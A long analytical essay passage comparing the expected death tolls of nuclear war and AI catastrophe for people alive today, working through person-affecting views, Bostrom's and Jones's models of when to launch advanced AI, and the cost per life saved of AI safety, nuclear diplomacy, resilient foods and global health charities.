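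Counting everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe gives totals nearly twice as high as presentism, which counts only people alive today, but neither group's ranking of the two risks changes in any row. The superforecasters' nuclear total is 1.4 times their AI total when everyone alive at the time counts, 1.6 times under presentism, and 1.8 times when measured in years of life. The experts' ratio hardly changes, because they expected a larger share of the AI risk to come before 2050. Disagreement about when AI becomes dangerous affects this comparison more than disagreement about which person-affecting view is right.

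Using a world average to estimate how many victims of a future nuclear war are alive today may understate the number. Szczepanski finds that people born after 2024 become the majority in sub-Saharan Africa in 2048, but not in China until after 2100. In the 16 Tg famine scenario, half of those who starve are in China. If that war happened in 2060, most of its Chinese victims would be people alive today.

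### The ages of the dead

Extinction today would kill people of every age, and they would lose an average of 45 years of life each. The average might be different for deaths in a famine. In past famines, small children and old people have usually died at the highest rates, partly because hunger makes infections more deadly. The famine models estimate only the number of deaths, not the ages of the dead.

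This pattern would affect who dies more than how many die, and the years lost might be much the same. A child under five loses about 70 years and a person over 65 loses about 13. If half the victims came from each group, the average would be about 42 years, close to the average for extinction. The average would be 51 years if two-thirds were children and 32 if two-thirds were over 65.

In the largest war, the ages of the dead can change the average loss even less. If 80% of people die, those killed lose an average of between about 39 years of life, if the survivors are the youngest fifth of humanity, and 52 years, if they are the oldest fifth. Past famines are also a poor guide to a catastrophe this large. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight, and no well-documented famine killed most of the people in a large country. There is therefore no good reason to count fewer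 lost years for a nuclear death than for a death from AI when comparing the totals.

Geography could make a modest difference. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world’s population is expected to change* puts the median age at 43 in Europe and 19 in Africa. The victims of a war that starved mainly northern countries would be older, on average, than those of an AI catastrophe that struck everywhere. But people in rich countries live longer, which offsets part of the difference in age. IPS estimates that a 65-year-old has 23 more years to live in Japan and 12 in Nigeria.

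### Lewis's estimate for the present generation

In 2018 Gregory Lewis estimated what preventing extinction would be worth to people already alive. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. He also assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut this to 0.99%. Each year of spending would then save about 330,000 expected years of life.

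Lewis's model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The model's average is presumably higher because it draws its inputs at random, and draws with a very small reduction in risk produce very high costs. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction was unlikely to be the best buy on a person-affecting view, but that it compared well with ordinary health spending in rich countries.

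Lewis's figure for the years at stake is too low. The world's median age is about 31 even now, and life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, so it understates how long a 38-year-old will live. If people alive today have an average of 45 years left, extinction would take away 370 billion years of life, about 50% more than he calculated. The other inputs are much less certain. Lewis noted that a tenfold change in the risk, or in the cost of reducing it, would change the result tenfold.

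Lewis deliberately modelled a single year. For a presentist, the same reduction in risk ten years later is worth less, because some of today's people will have died and the rest will be older. On the figures above, the later reduction would save nearly a fifth fewer years of life. Lewis thought extinction risk was probably lower now than it would be later in the century, which also makes spending today look worse.

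The estimate also covers only extinction. By the XPT superforecasters' medians, extinction accounts for about 6% of expected deaths from nuclear war and about 42% of those from AI. A presentist who used Lewis's method to compare the two would therefore leave out nearly all the expected nuclear deaths.

### One young man's chance of dying from AI

In 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, tried to work out what was most likely to kill him in the next 30 years. For AI, he combined Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that it would then have a 7.9% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. For everything else, he used British actuarial tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

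He found a 3.7% chance of dying from AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from other causes. If he died in that period, the chance that AI would be responsible was

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

This figure is high partly because young people in Britain rarely die. For a 70-year-old, the same 3.7% risk would be small compared with the ordinary risk of death. Counting deaths over a longer period would also lower the share, because everyone eventually dies, while the AI risk in his model can never exceed 7.9%.

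His largest error was to treat Carlsmith's 7.9% as a chance of death. Carlsmith was mainly estimating the chance that people would lose power permanently, which many of them might survive. The estimate is also very uncertain. AI's share would fall from 41% to about 6% if the true AI risk were ten times lower, and rise to about 87% if it were ten times higher.

His calculation left out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes. When a reader pointed this out, he agreed that the result was not an argument for putting AI ahead of them. The XPT totals help compare AI with nuclear weapons. Spread over 8.2 billion people, the experts' medians give an average person a 1.1% chance of dying from nuclear weapons and a 2.3% chance of dying from AI by 2050. The superforecasters' medians give 0.6% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for AI.

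A Briton's nuclear risk is probably higher than average. In the 150 Tg scenario, famine kills about 95% of people in the United Kingdom but nobody in Argentina if Argentina stops exporting food. Someone who cares mainly about family and neighbours could therefore reasonably rank nuclear war higher if they live in London than if they live in Buenos Aires, while an AI that killed everyone would be equally dangerous in both cities.

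### Children born in 2040

Someone who is a neartermist only because the far future is hard to predict doesn't have to accept a person-affecting view, and may think that a new happy life is good in itself. The two positions differ most clearly on how to count a child born in 2040.

| View | She is born in 2040 and a catastrophe kills her in 2045 | She is never born because humanity dies out in 2035 |
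|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Necessitarianism | Counts if she, or a counterpart, would be born whatever we choose | Doesn't count |
| Actualism | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Neartermism that values new lives | Counts | Counts as a lost life |

Szczepanski's formula for the value of a policy keeps these questions apart:

V = Σ σᵗ [C + αD]

Here C is the number of people alive today who will still be alive in year t, and D is the number of people alive in year t who are born after today. The weight α is 0 for a presentist and 1 for someone who counts later-born people fully. The discount factor σ makes each year count for slightly less than the year before. A presentist can choose not to discount at all, while a neartermist can set α to 1 and discount heavily, or stop adding after 30 years.

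Discounting reduces the weight of people born later, so it can resemble a person-affecting view. These people account for 68% of all the years people are expected to live between 2024 and 2150, but a 3% annual discount lowers their share to 38%. A neartermist who discounts at 3% still gives a child born in 2040 about two-thirds of the weight of one born today, whereas a presentist gives her none.

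Extinction is somewhat worse for a neartermist who also values new lives. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if humanity died out in 2035, a neartermist looking ahead to 2055 would add about 2.6 billion missing people to the roughly 8.8 billion who had died, making extinction about 30% worse. A nuclear war would also prevent births, though far fewer if most people survived. Counting these missing lives would make AI catastrophe worse relative to nuclear war, but by much less than counting the trillions of future lives that longtermists include.

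## Should AI's possible benefits to living people be set against its deaths?

Unlike nuclear war, advanced AI might also bring large benefits to people alive today, such as cures for diseases and treatments that slow ageing. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and old age. The median forecast of the 2026 expert panel implies about 195 million deaths from AI by 2100, roughly as many as now occur in three years from all causes. If AI could prevent most ordinary deaths, someone who considers only people alive today might accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to get it sooner.

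A longtermist would usually refuse to set AI's possible benefits to living people against the deaths it might cause. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million people alive today, about as many as die in 16 months. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, the same reduction also saves an expected trillion of them, as many as would die in 16,000 years at the current rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar split over faster scientific progress. Neither superforecasters nor experts predict enough extra deaths per year to cancel much of the gain in health and income. But a reader who expects more than a century of further prosperity would probably not endanger that prosperity for those gains.

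### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching an AI far more capable than humans would lengthen the lives of people alive today. He compares building such a system to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die within months, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

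(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure is of little use for real decisions, because hardly anyone has to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. Someone who would accept a 50% risk rather than never have superintelligence could still prefer to wait ten years if that lowered the risk to 10%.

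### When waiting is worth it

During a delay, people die whom AI might have saved, but researchers have time to make it safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year. Rearranging his solution shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r measures how fast the risk is falling (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at 0.07%, so with a 10% yearly fall the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The wait is 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If the risk falls faster, it is worth waiting until it is lower, but waiting achieves little if the risk hardly falls at all.

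The 2.5% death rate is too high for judging a short delay. It is the constant rate at which people would live another 40 years on average, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon. The actual rate is about 0.76% a year. It will rise as today's population ages, but should still average only about 1% a year between now and 2050. This makes a large difference to Bostrom's results:

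| Yearly fall in risk | Launch below, at 2.5% deaths a year | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Launch below, at 1% deaths a year | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 46% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 8% | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 1.3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.4% | 1.7 years |

With the more realistic death rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of more than eight years instead of eight months. A 5% risk would still be low enough to launch immediately. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and extinction must be less likely than that. The model therefore supports a long delay mainly for people who are more worried than the median expert, unless safety research is advancing very quickly.

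Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, and the rate may change. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they can study a finished system. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away and the risk, initially 20%, falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best time to launch is about nine months after the system is ready. If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best plan would be to build it at once and launch it after 1.3 years.

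The advice to hurry depends on that burst of safety progress, which is an assumption about systems nobody has built. These scenarios also use the 2.5% death rate, so their pauses are probably too short.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones weighed this benefit against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024). In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones chose these numbers only for illustration.

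People should keep using AI until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, using AI is worthwhile until v reaches 10. The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

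How quickly v rises depends on γ, a number economists call risk aversion. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being never exceeds a fixed ceiling.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
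| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 2, the model puts an average American's well-being at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the best choice for every γ in the table is not to use AI. The size of the population cancels out of the calculation, so this caution doesn't come from counting future generations.

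The case for accepting a large risk depends much more on life extension than on wealth, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, people may reasonably accept large extinction risks even when γ is 2 or more. Bostrom's simple rule would justify a risk of up to 50% if AI doubled everyone's remaining years.

Jones's first model leaves out the possibility that a delay makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended it to include a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his calculations. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

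### How likely are the gains?

Surviving the arrival of superintelligence does not guarantee a life of 1,400 years. Ageing might be hard to treat even for a very capable AI, treatments would need testing, and poor people might not get them. If survivors have only a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise get the usual 40, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 25%.

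People may also care less about years in the distant future. Bostrom tests a 3% annual discount, which lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. He also allows for each additional year being worth less than the one before, and acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But his adjustment, which comes from research on health preferences, is mild. Applied to plain years of life, it still implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which many would surely refuse.

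Some outcomes might be worse than death. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter worried that a few powerful people could control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that machines able to do every job would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the danger of cruelty. The chance of outcomes worse than death lowers the risk a person should accept. But Bostrom notes that people might survive even if AI escaped human control, so the acceptable chance of losing control would be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

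Life extension might not require superintelligence. One commenter in the online discussion suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer delay, and said progress in ageing research would be better still. But he thinks ageing research has been slow and social obstacles keep people away from cryonics. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Less powerful AI could speed up ageing research, so even someone who badly wants a longer life has a reason to invest in that research before taking a large risk. Someone who is already 85 would benefit less from this approach.

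### Who takes the risk, and who agrees to it

No single launch date is best for everyone. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so she loses almost no chance of survival by waiting a year, and gains if the risk of catastrophe falls. For someone with a 7% chance of dying in the next year, the same formula gives a best launch time of when that risk drops below about 40%, assuming it falls 10% a year. Launching then would expose the 20-year-old to the same risk of dying in a catastrophe.

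In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because they gain more from extra consumption. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. This argument assumes that the benefits would reach them. Bostrom also considers the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. That view favours waiting, because an earlier launch could deprive the young of their chance of reaching 70. He rejects it, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which AI might remove.

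In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. In the online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient decides whether to have surgery but may still want to know the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison fails on consent, because a patient risks only her own life and a company that launched a dangerous AI would risk everyone's.

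Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the models leave out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out the consequences of one moral view and would not endorse it as the whole truth. Kulveit's objection is harder for someone who holds that view to dismiss than the other critic's, because parents who care what happens after they die have a reason for caution even if future people don't count in their own right.

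### Slowing AI compared with making it safer

These possible benefits don't change the expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe, so they don't affect how AI compares with nuclear war on that measure. Similarly, an operation with a 5% death rate kills one patient in twenty, however much it helps the other nineteen. The benefits do affect which ways of reducing AI risk are worth their drawbacks.

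Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, and a policy would cut it to 4%. If the policy is a two-year delay, about 124 million people will die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If a successful AI would have saved them all, the delay accounts for about 118 million expected deaths, allowing for the 5% chance that AI would have killed them anyway. The next table shows the result in millions of lives.

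| Policy | Catastrophe deaths prevented | Deaths AI would have prevented | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay, if a successful AI is certain to end ordinary deaths | 82 | 118 | −36 |
| Two-year delay, if there is a 10% chance of this | 82 | 12 | 70 |
| Safer AI, launched on the same date | 82 | 0 | 82 |
| An equal reduction in nuclear deaths | 82 | 0 | 82 |

The delay saves lives overall unless there is more than about a 70% chance that a successful AI would end ordinary deaths almost at once. A chance that high seems far too optimistic, since even excellent treatments take years to reach billions of people. But the result depends heavily on how much the delay reduces the risk. If two years of delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would save about 8 million lives, and a 7% chance that AI would end ordinary deaths almost at once would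 be enough to make the delay a net loss.

A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that slowing AI tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the AI risk is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it if the AI risk is low. Bostrom mentions that a large nuclear war could happen during the wait. This possibility adds little to the deaths expected among living people during a delay. The XPT medians imply about 1.3 million expected nuclear deaths a year for superforecasters and 2.9 million for experts, or 2% to 5% of the number who die of ordinary causes.

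Attempts to slow AI could also backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, development might move to less careful companies or countries, computers might improve so much during a pause that AI leaps ahead afterwards, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. He thinks a pause is less likely to cause such problems if the leading developer uses its head start to do extra safety work. At present any lead is only a few months, which leaves little time for that work. He draws no policy conclusion from his models, and they don't support one on their own.

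AI's possible cures are not a reason to oppose safety work that doesn't delay its launch. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much people would pay to make it less dangerous. He gives no weight to future generations. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's yearly output of $85,000 per person.

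In his main example, Jones assumes that the chance of extinction in the next decade is 1% and that safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best share to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Across the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1% is usually worthwhile. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that achieves little. Jones had no data on how well safety spending works, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The results still suggest that safety work can be worth a great deal to people who care only about those already alive.

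Slowing AI and making it safer can be hard to separate. Careful testing takes time, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes Jones's proposal as moving money from the AI race to safety research, which could slow AI somewhat. But safety work could also bring the benefits sooner if it made people confident enough to use a system they would otherwise hold back.

Reducing the risk of nuclear war does not delay medical cures. Nuclear weapons may save lives by deterring conventional wars, so someone who thinks deterrence works could object that disarmament would cause deaths. That objection does not apply to more reliable warning systems or to better communication during a crisis.

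## Where would extra money save more living people?

The larger risk is not always the better place for the next dollar. A donor or a government also needs to know how much of each risk the money would remove. The expected cost of saving one life is

C / (f × P × D)

where C is the sum spent, P the chance of a catastrophe, D the average number it kills, and f the share of the risk that the money removes. P × D is the expected death toll. Imagine one hazard with 400 million expected deaths and another with 100 million. If $1 billion removes 0.1% of the larger risk, it saves 400,000 people at $2,500 each. If the same sum removes 1% of the smaller risk, it saves a million people at $1,000 each.

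Forecasters have spent years on P, and climate scientists on D. For both nuclear war and AI, f is mostly guesswork.

### A comparison that counts only current lives

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tested a claim then popular among people worried about AI, that you don't need to care about future generations to put extinction risks first. He estimated the cost per life saved for several approaches, giving no weight to future people. For health charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets, he used a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

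| Use of the money | Sum spent | Share of the risk removed | Chance over a century | Deaths | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion | 1% | 10% | 8 billion | $375 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion | 1% | 40% | 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | – | – | – | – | $4,500 |

The AI line starts with a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of such spending. He took the 10% from Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe and assumed that any such catastrophe would kill everyone. The median forecasts of the 2026 panel imply fewer deaths by 2100, about 195 million for experts and 84 million for superforecasters. With Lifland's other inputs unchanged, saving a life through AI safety costs about $1,500 using the experts' forecast or $3,600 using the superforecasters',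 much closer to the figure for global health.

The nuclear estimate is weaker still. Lifland knew of no estimate of how far money reduces the risk of nuclear war, so he borrowed one from biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks of disease. A biosecurity paper had conservatively estimated that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1%. Lifland thought the money would go further. His figure for biosecurity, about $1,000 per life, amounts to assuming that it goes 100 times as far, but for nuclear war he assumed only 10 times. Assuming 100 times for nuclear war as well would lower the cost to $125 per life, a third of the AI figure, while making no adjustment would raise it to $12,500. The order of the two risks in his table therefore depends on how much he adjusted an estimate from biosecurity.

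His nuclear probability doesn't match his death toll either. The 40% comes from a range of 10% to 85% for a nuclear war of any kind, while 5 billion is an estimate for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war over a century at about 5%, and using that figure would raise the cost from $1,250 to $10,000 per life. The AI and nuclear estimates both count everyone killed over 100 years. If the risk is steady, only about half of those people are alive today, so counting only them would roughly double both costs.

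Lifland offered the numbers as a first pass and concluded only that the options were about equally good, give or take a factor of 10 or 100. That was enough for his purpose. Someone who leaves out future people has no overwhelming reason to put AI ahead of mosquito nets. (He also put animal welfare at $450 for the equivalent of one human life, a figure that depends almost entirely on how much a chicken counts.)

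Another line in his table, for work on extinction risks in general, gave $125 to $1,250 per life, based on a proposal that a fund should pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. A reader objected that this was circular, because a donor's willingness to pay a certain amount per life doesn't show that anyone can save lives for that amount. The man who made the proposal replied that donors who followed it might still save living people more cheaply than health charities do, but he said that much of his figure came from an afternoon's thinking. He added that some of the projects he favoured, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would not stop most people from dying.

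GiveWell's estimate is based on years of research. The AI and nuclear estimates are rougher, which is a reason to discount them as well as to call them uncertain. Anyone who compares many rough estimates and picks the most attractive will tend to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is.

### What $500 million might buy in nuclear diplomacy

The 2024 nuclear survey allows a calculation that borrows nothing from biosecurity. Williams and colleagues asked participants about a secure communications network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could speak to one another in a crisis, in pairs or in larger groups. Some rivals already have hotlines, and the network would build on them. The median expert gave a 15% chance that states would set it up, or 25% if a nonprofit had $500 million to work for it, and thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%.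 Applied to the experts' 5% risk by 2045, the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by

(0.25 − 0.15) × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00125

or an eighth of a percentage point. If a nuclear catastrophe kills 500 million people on average, that saves 625,000 lives at $800 each. The superforecasters' medians were a rise from 10% to 18%, a 15% cut and a 1% risk. With these the money saves 60,000 lives at about $8,300 each. GiveWell's $4,500 falls between the two, so the choice between the network and health charities depends on which group one believes.

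The next table repeats the calculation for three other policies. In a failsafe review, each nuclear-armed government looks for ways a false alarm, fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plans how to prevent it. The percentages before and after each arrow are the chances of adoption without and with the $500 million.

| Policy | Experts: adoption | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: cost per life | Superforecasters: adoption | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cost per life |
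|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 15% → 25% | 25% | $800 | 10% → 18% | 15% | $8,300 |
| Failsafe reviews | 15% → 30% | 20% | $670 | 7% → 10% | 10% | $33,000 |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% → 20% | 10% | $2,000 | 4% → 5% | 3% | $330,000 |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | 6.5% → 10% | 10% | $5,700 | 5% → 7% | 5% | $100,000 |

As with the XPT forecasts, multiplying medians gives only a rough guide, because the expert with the median view of the risk may not be the one with the median view of the network. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a 1.25-percentage-point cut in risk from the network, but when Williams and colleagues calculated the cut for each expert separately, the median was 0.85 points. For superforecasters, it was 0.1 points rather than 0.15. The median expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption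 by 1.4, and the median superforecaster by 1.3, both lower than the figures calculated from the group medians. Using these individual estimates raises the cost per life to about $2,000 for experts and $33,000 for superforecasters.

Using means would bring the experts' figure back down. A quarter of the experts thought the network would cut the risk by at least 4.4 percentage points, and another quarter by at least 0.85 points. None thought it would raise the risk, so the mean of their estimates is at least 1.3 points.

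The assumed toll of 500 million matters just as much. The low, middle and high estimates used earlier to compare the two risks imply averages of 60 million, 730 million and 3.65 billion deaths per nuclear catastrophe. The network would then cost $6,700, $550 or $110 per life saved on the experts' medians, and $69,000, $5,700 or $1,100 on the superforecasters'. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because they asked only about wars that kill at least 10 million people, while much of the benefit of prevention probably lies in rare wars that kill far more. The network might be more or less effective at helping leaders stop a large war than a small one.

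Participants who expected little from the network pointed out that states have sometimes left existing hotlines unused, and that a government could use a new one to spread false information. Critics of failsafe reviews thought accidents were a small part of the danger. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from policies in general. The survey asked only about $500 million, so it is unclear what a smaller sum would buy.

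Policies that lower the risk could save many lives if governments can be persuaded to adopt them. The median expert thought six policies together, including all four in the table, would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill 500 million people, that reduction would save 10 million lives in expectation. Saving as many through health charities, at $4,500 each, would cost $45 billion. The superforecasters' median was 0.3 points, or 1.5 million lives, which health charities could save for about $7 billion.

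### Does AI safety still have cheap lives to save?

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, modelled what money does for AI safety in more detail than Lifland. Their average inputs were:

- 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive;
- doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes;
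- the first researcher added does 1.4 times as much good as the average one among the next 500, because returns diminish;
- adding one researcher now adds 2.3 to the eventual total, since people draw others into the field;
- a researcher's career costs $6 million.

Paying for one career then removes

2.3 × 1.4 × 3% / 500 = 0.019%

of the risk. The model puts that risk at about 5.4% on average and assumes that a catastrophe kills 9 billion people. One career therefore saves about 95,000 people, for roughly $63 each. The full model draws its inputs from wide ranges, and its estimates run from $16 to $12,000. The effect of doubling the work is the largest unknown, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. The figures also lean towards optimism, because they treat every existential catastrophe from AI as the death of everyone and leave out the salaries of the people whom the first researcher brings in.

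Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of the total removes the same share of the risk. The value of the next dollar then falls in proportion to the money already committed. If S is everything that people will spend on AI safety before dangerous systems arrive, E is the expected number of AI deaths, and each doubling removes 3% of the risk, the next dollar saves lives at a cost of

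S × ln 2 / (0.03 × E)

each. The table applies this to the 2026 panel's expected deaths. Its last column shows what happens if each doubling removes only 0.3%.

| Total spending on AI safety | Experts (195 million deaths) | Superforecasters (84 million deaths) | Experts, if doubling removes 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $120 | $280 | $1,200 |
| $10 billion | $1,200 | $2,800 | $12,000 |
| $50 billion | $5,900 | $13,800 | $59,000 |

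By the experts' figures, AI safety spending saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities until the total spent reaches about $38 billion. By the superforecasters' figures, the limit is about $16 billion. If doubling spending removes only 0.3% of the risk, the experts' limit drops to about $4 billion.

This makes older estimates a poor guide for a donor in 2026. Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, though donors had already pledged over $1 billion. If expected total spending has grown tenfold since an estimate was made, the cost per life saved has grown tenfold too, unless the danger has also grown or researchers have become more productive. Money that others will give later also counts, because it will fund the best remaining projects whether or not a particular donor gives today.

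A writer for 80,000 Hours made a similar point in reply to Lifland. He thought the first billion dollars spent on extinction risks was probably very effective, but that the field would spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and that extra donations at that level would do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise Lifland's $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, so health charities would almost always be cheaper. Several people with grantmaking experience also thought Lifland's starting figure was too optimistic about the projects a donor could find.

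Returns may not diminish so smoothly. Lifland replied that AI safety was so young a field that there might have been few easy gains for early funding to use up. If researchers learn most when they can study advanced systems directly, as Bostrom expects, a dollar spent in 2026 might achieve more than one spent in 2016. But Lifland was unsure whether past work, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm. For example, a safety technique that makes AI more useful can also speed up its development.

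The same formula helps explain why a well-funded cause can be poor value even when the risk is large. Denkenberger and colleagues say that the world already spends billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war. Suppose that the total is $40 billion over 20 years, that doubling it would remove 3% of the risk, and that the XPT nuclear experts' figure of 228 million expected deaths is right. The next dollar would then save lives at about $4,100 each, close to what it costs to save them with mosquito nets. But this is an average across a whole field, so it is a weak guide to the value of a single neglected project, which the crisis network might be.

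### Food for a year without harvests

Preparing to feed people after a catastrophe is much less crowded than preventing one. Researchers use the name resilient foods for seaweed, edible microbes and other foods that need little sunlight. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that less than $1 million had gone directly into preparing them for a disaster, much of it in the form of volunteers' time. They compare the costs of saving people alive today as follows:

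| Use of the money | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, for a loss of about 10% of the world's food | $0.20 to $400 |
| AI safety | $16 to $12,000 |
| Global health | $900 to $7,000 |

The food estimate comes from an earlier study and covers losses of 3% to 30% of the world's food, rather than nuclear winter. Such losses could follow extreme weather on several continents, a new crop disease, a volcanic eruption or a regional nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues put the chance of such a loss at 1% to 3% a year, so much of the benefit would come even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. For disasters that block the sun, they cite a cost of $1 to $20,000 per American life saved.

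The costs are low because they cover only planning, research and pilot plants, at roughly $40 million to $100 million. People would still have to pay for the food during the disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count against the plan, because without it stored food would become so expensive that people would spend more and still starve. A bigger doubt is whether the plans would lead to enough factories and fields in time, especially after a war. The team has links to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, so an outside estimate would be valuable. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, resilient foods would usually be cheaper than global health.

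The paper's main result measures the share of humanity's long-term potential that each dollar protects, so it does not help someone who counts only living people. The version of the model based on a survey of researchers gives an 84% chance that the 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods does more good than the next dollar for AI safety, and a 98% chance that the next dollar for resilient foods does. A second version, with inputs chosen by Sandberg, gives 93% and 99%.

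Those percentages depend on how badly a nuclear war would damage the future of civilisation. Survey respondents put the loss of humanity's potential at 42% on average, while Sandberg put it at 7%. Only 8 of the 32 people invited to the survey replied, including two of the paper's authors. Both versions also put the chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia at 0.5% to 0.6% a year, nearly 20 times the roughly 0.03% implied by the 2024 nuclear experts. Full-scale war accounts for almost all the benefit in Sandberg's version, so a probability that low would wipe out the 100 millionth dollar's lead there, but not the lead of the next dollar spent.

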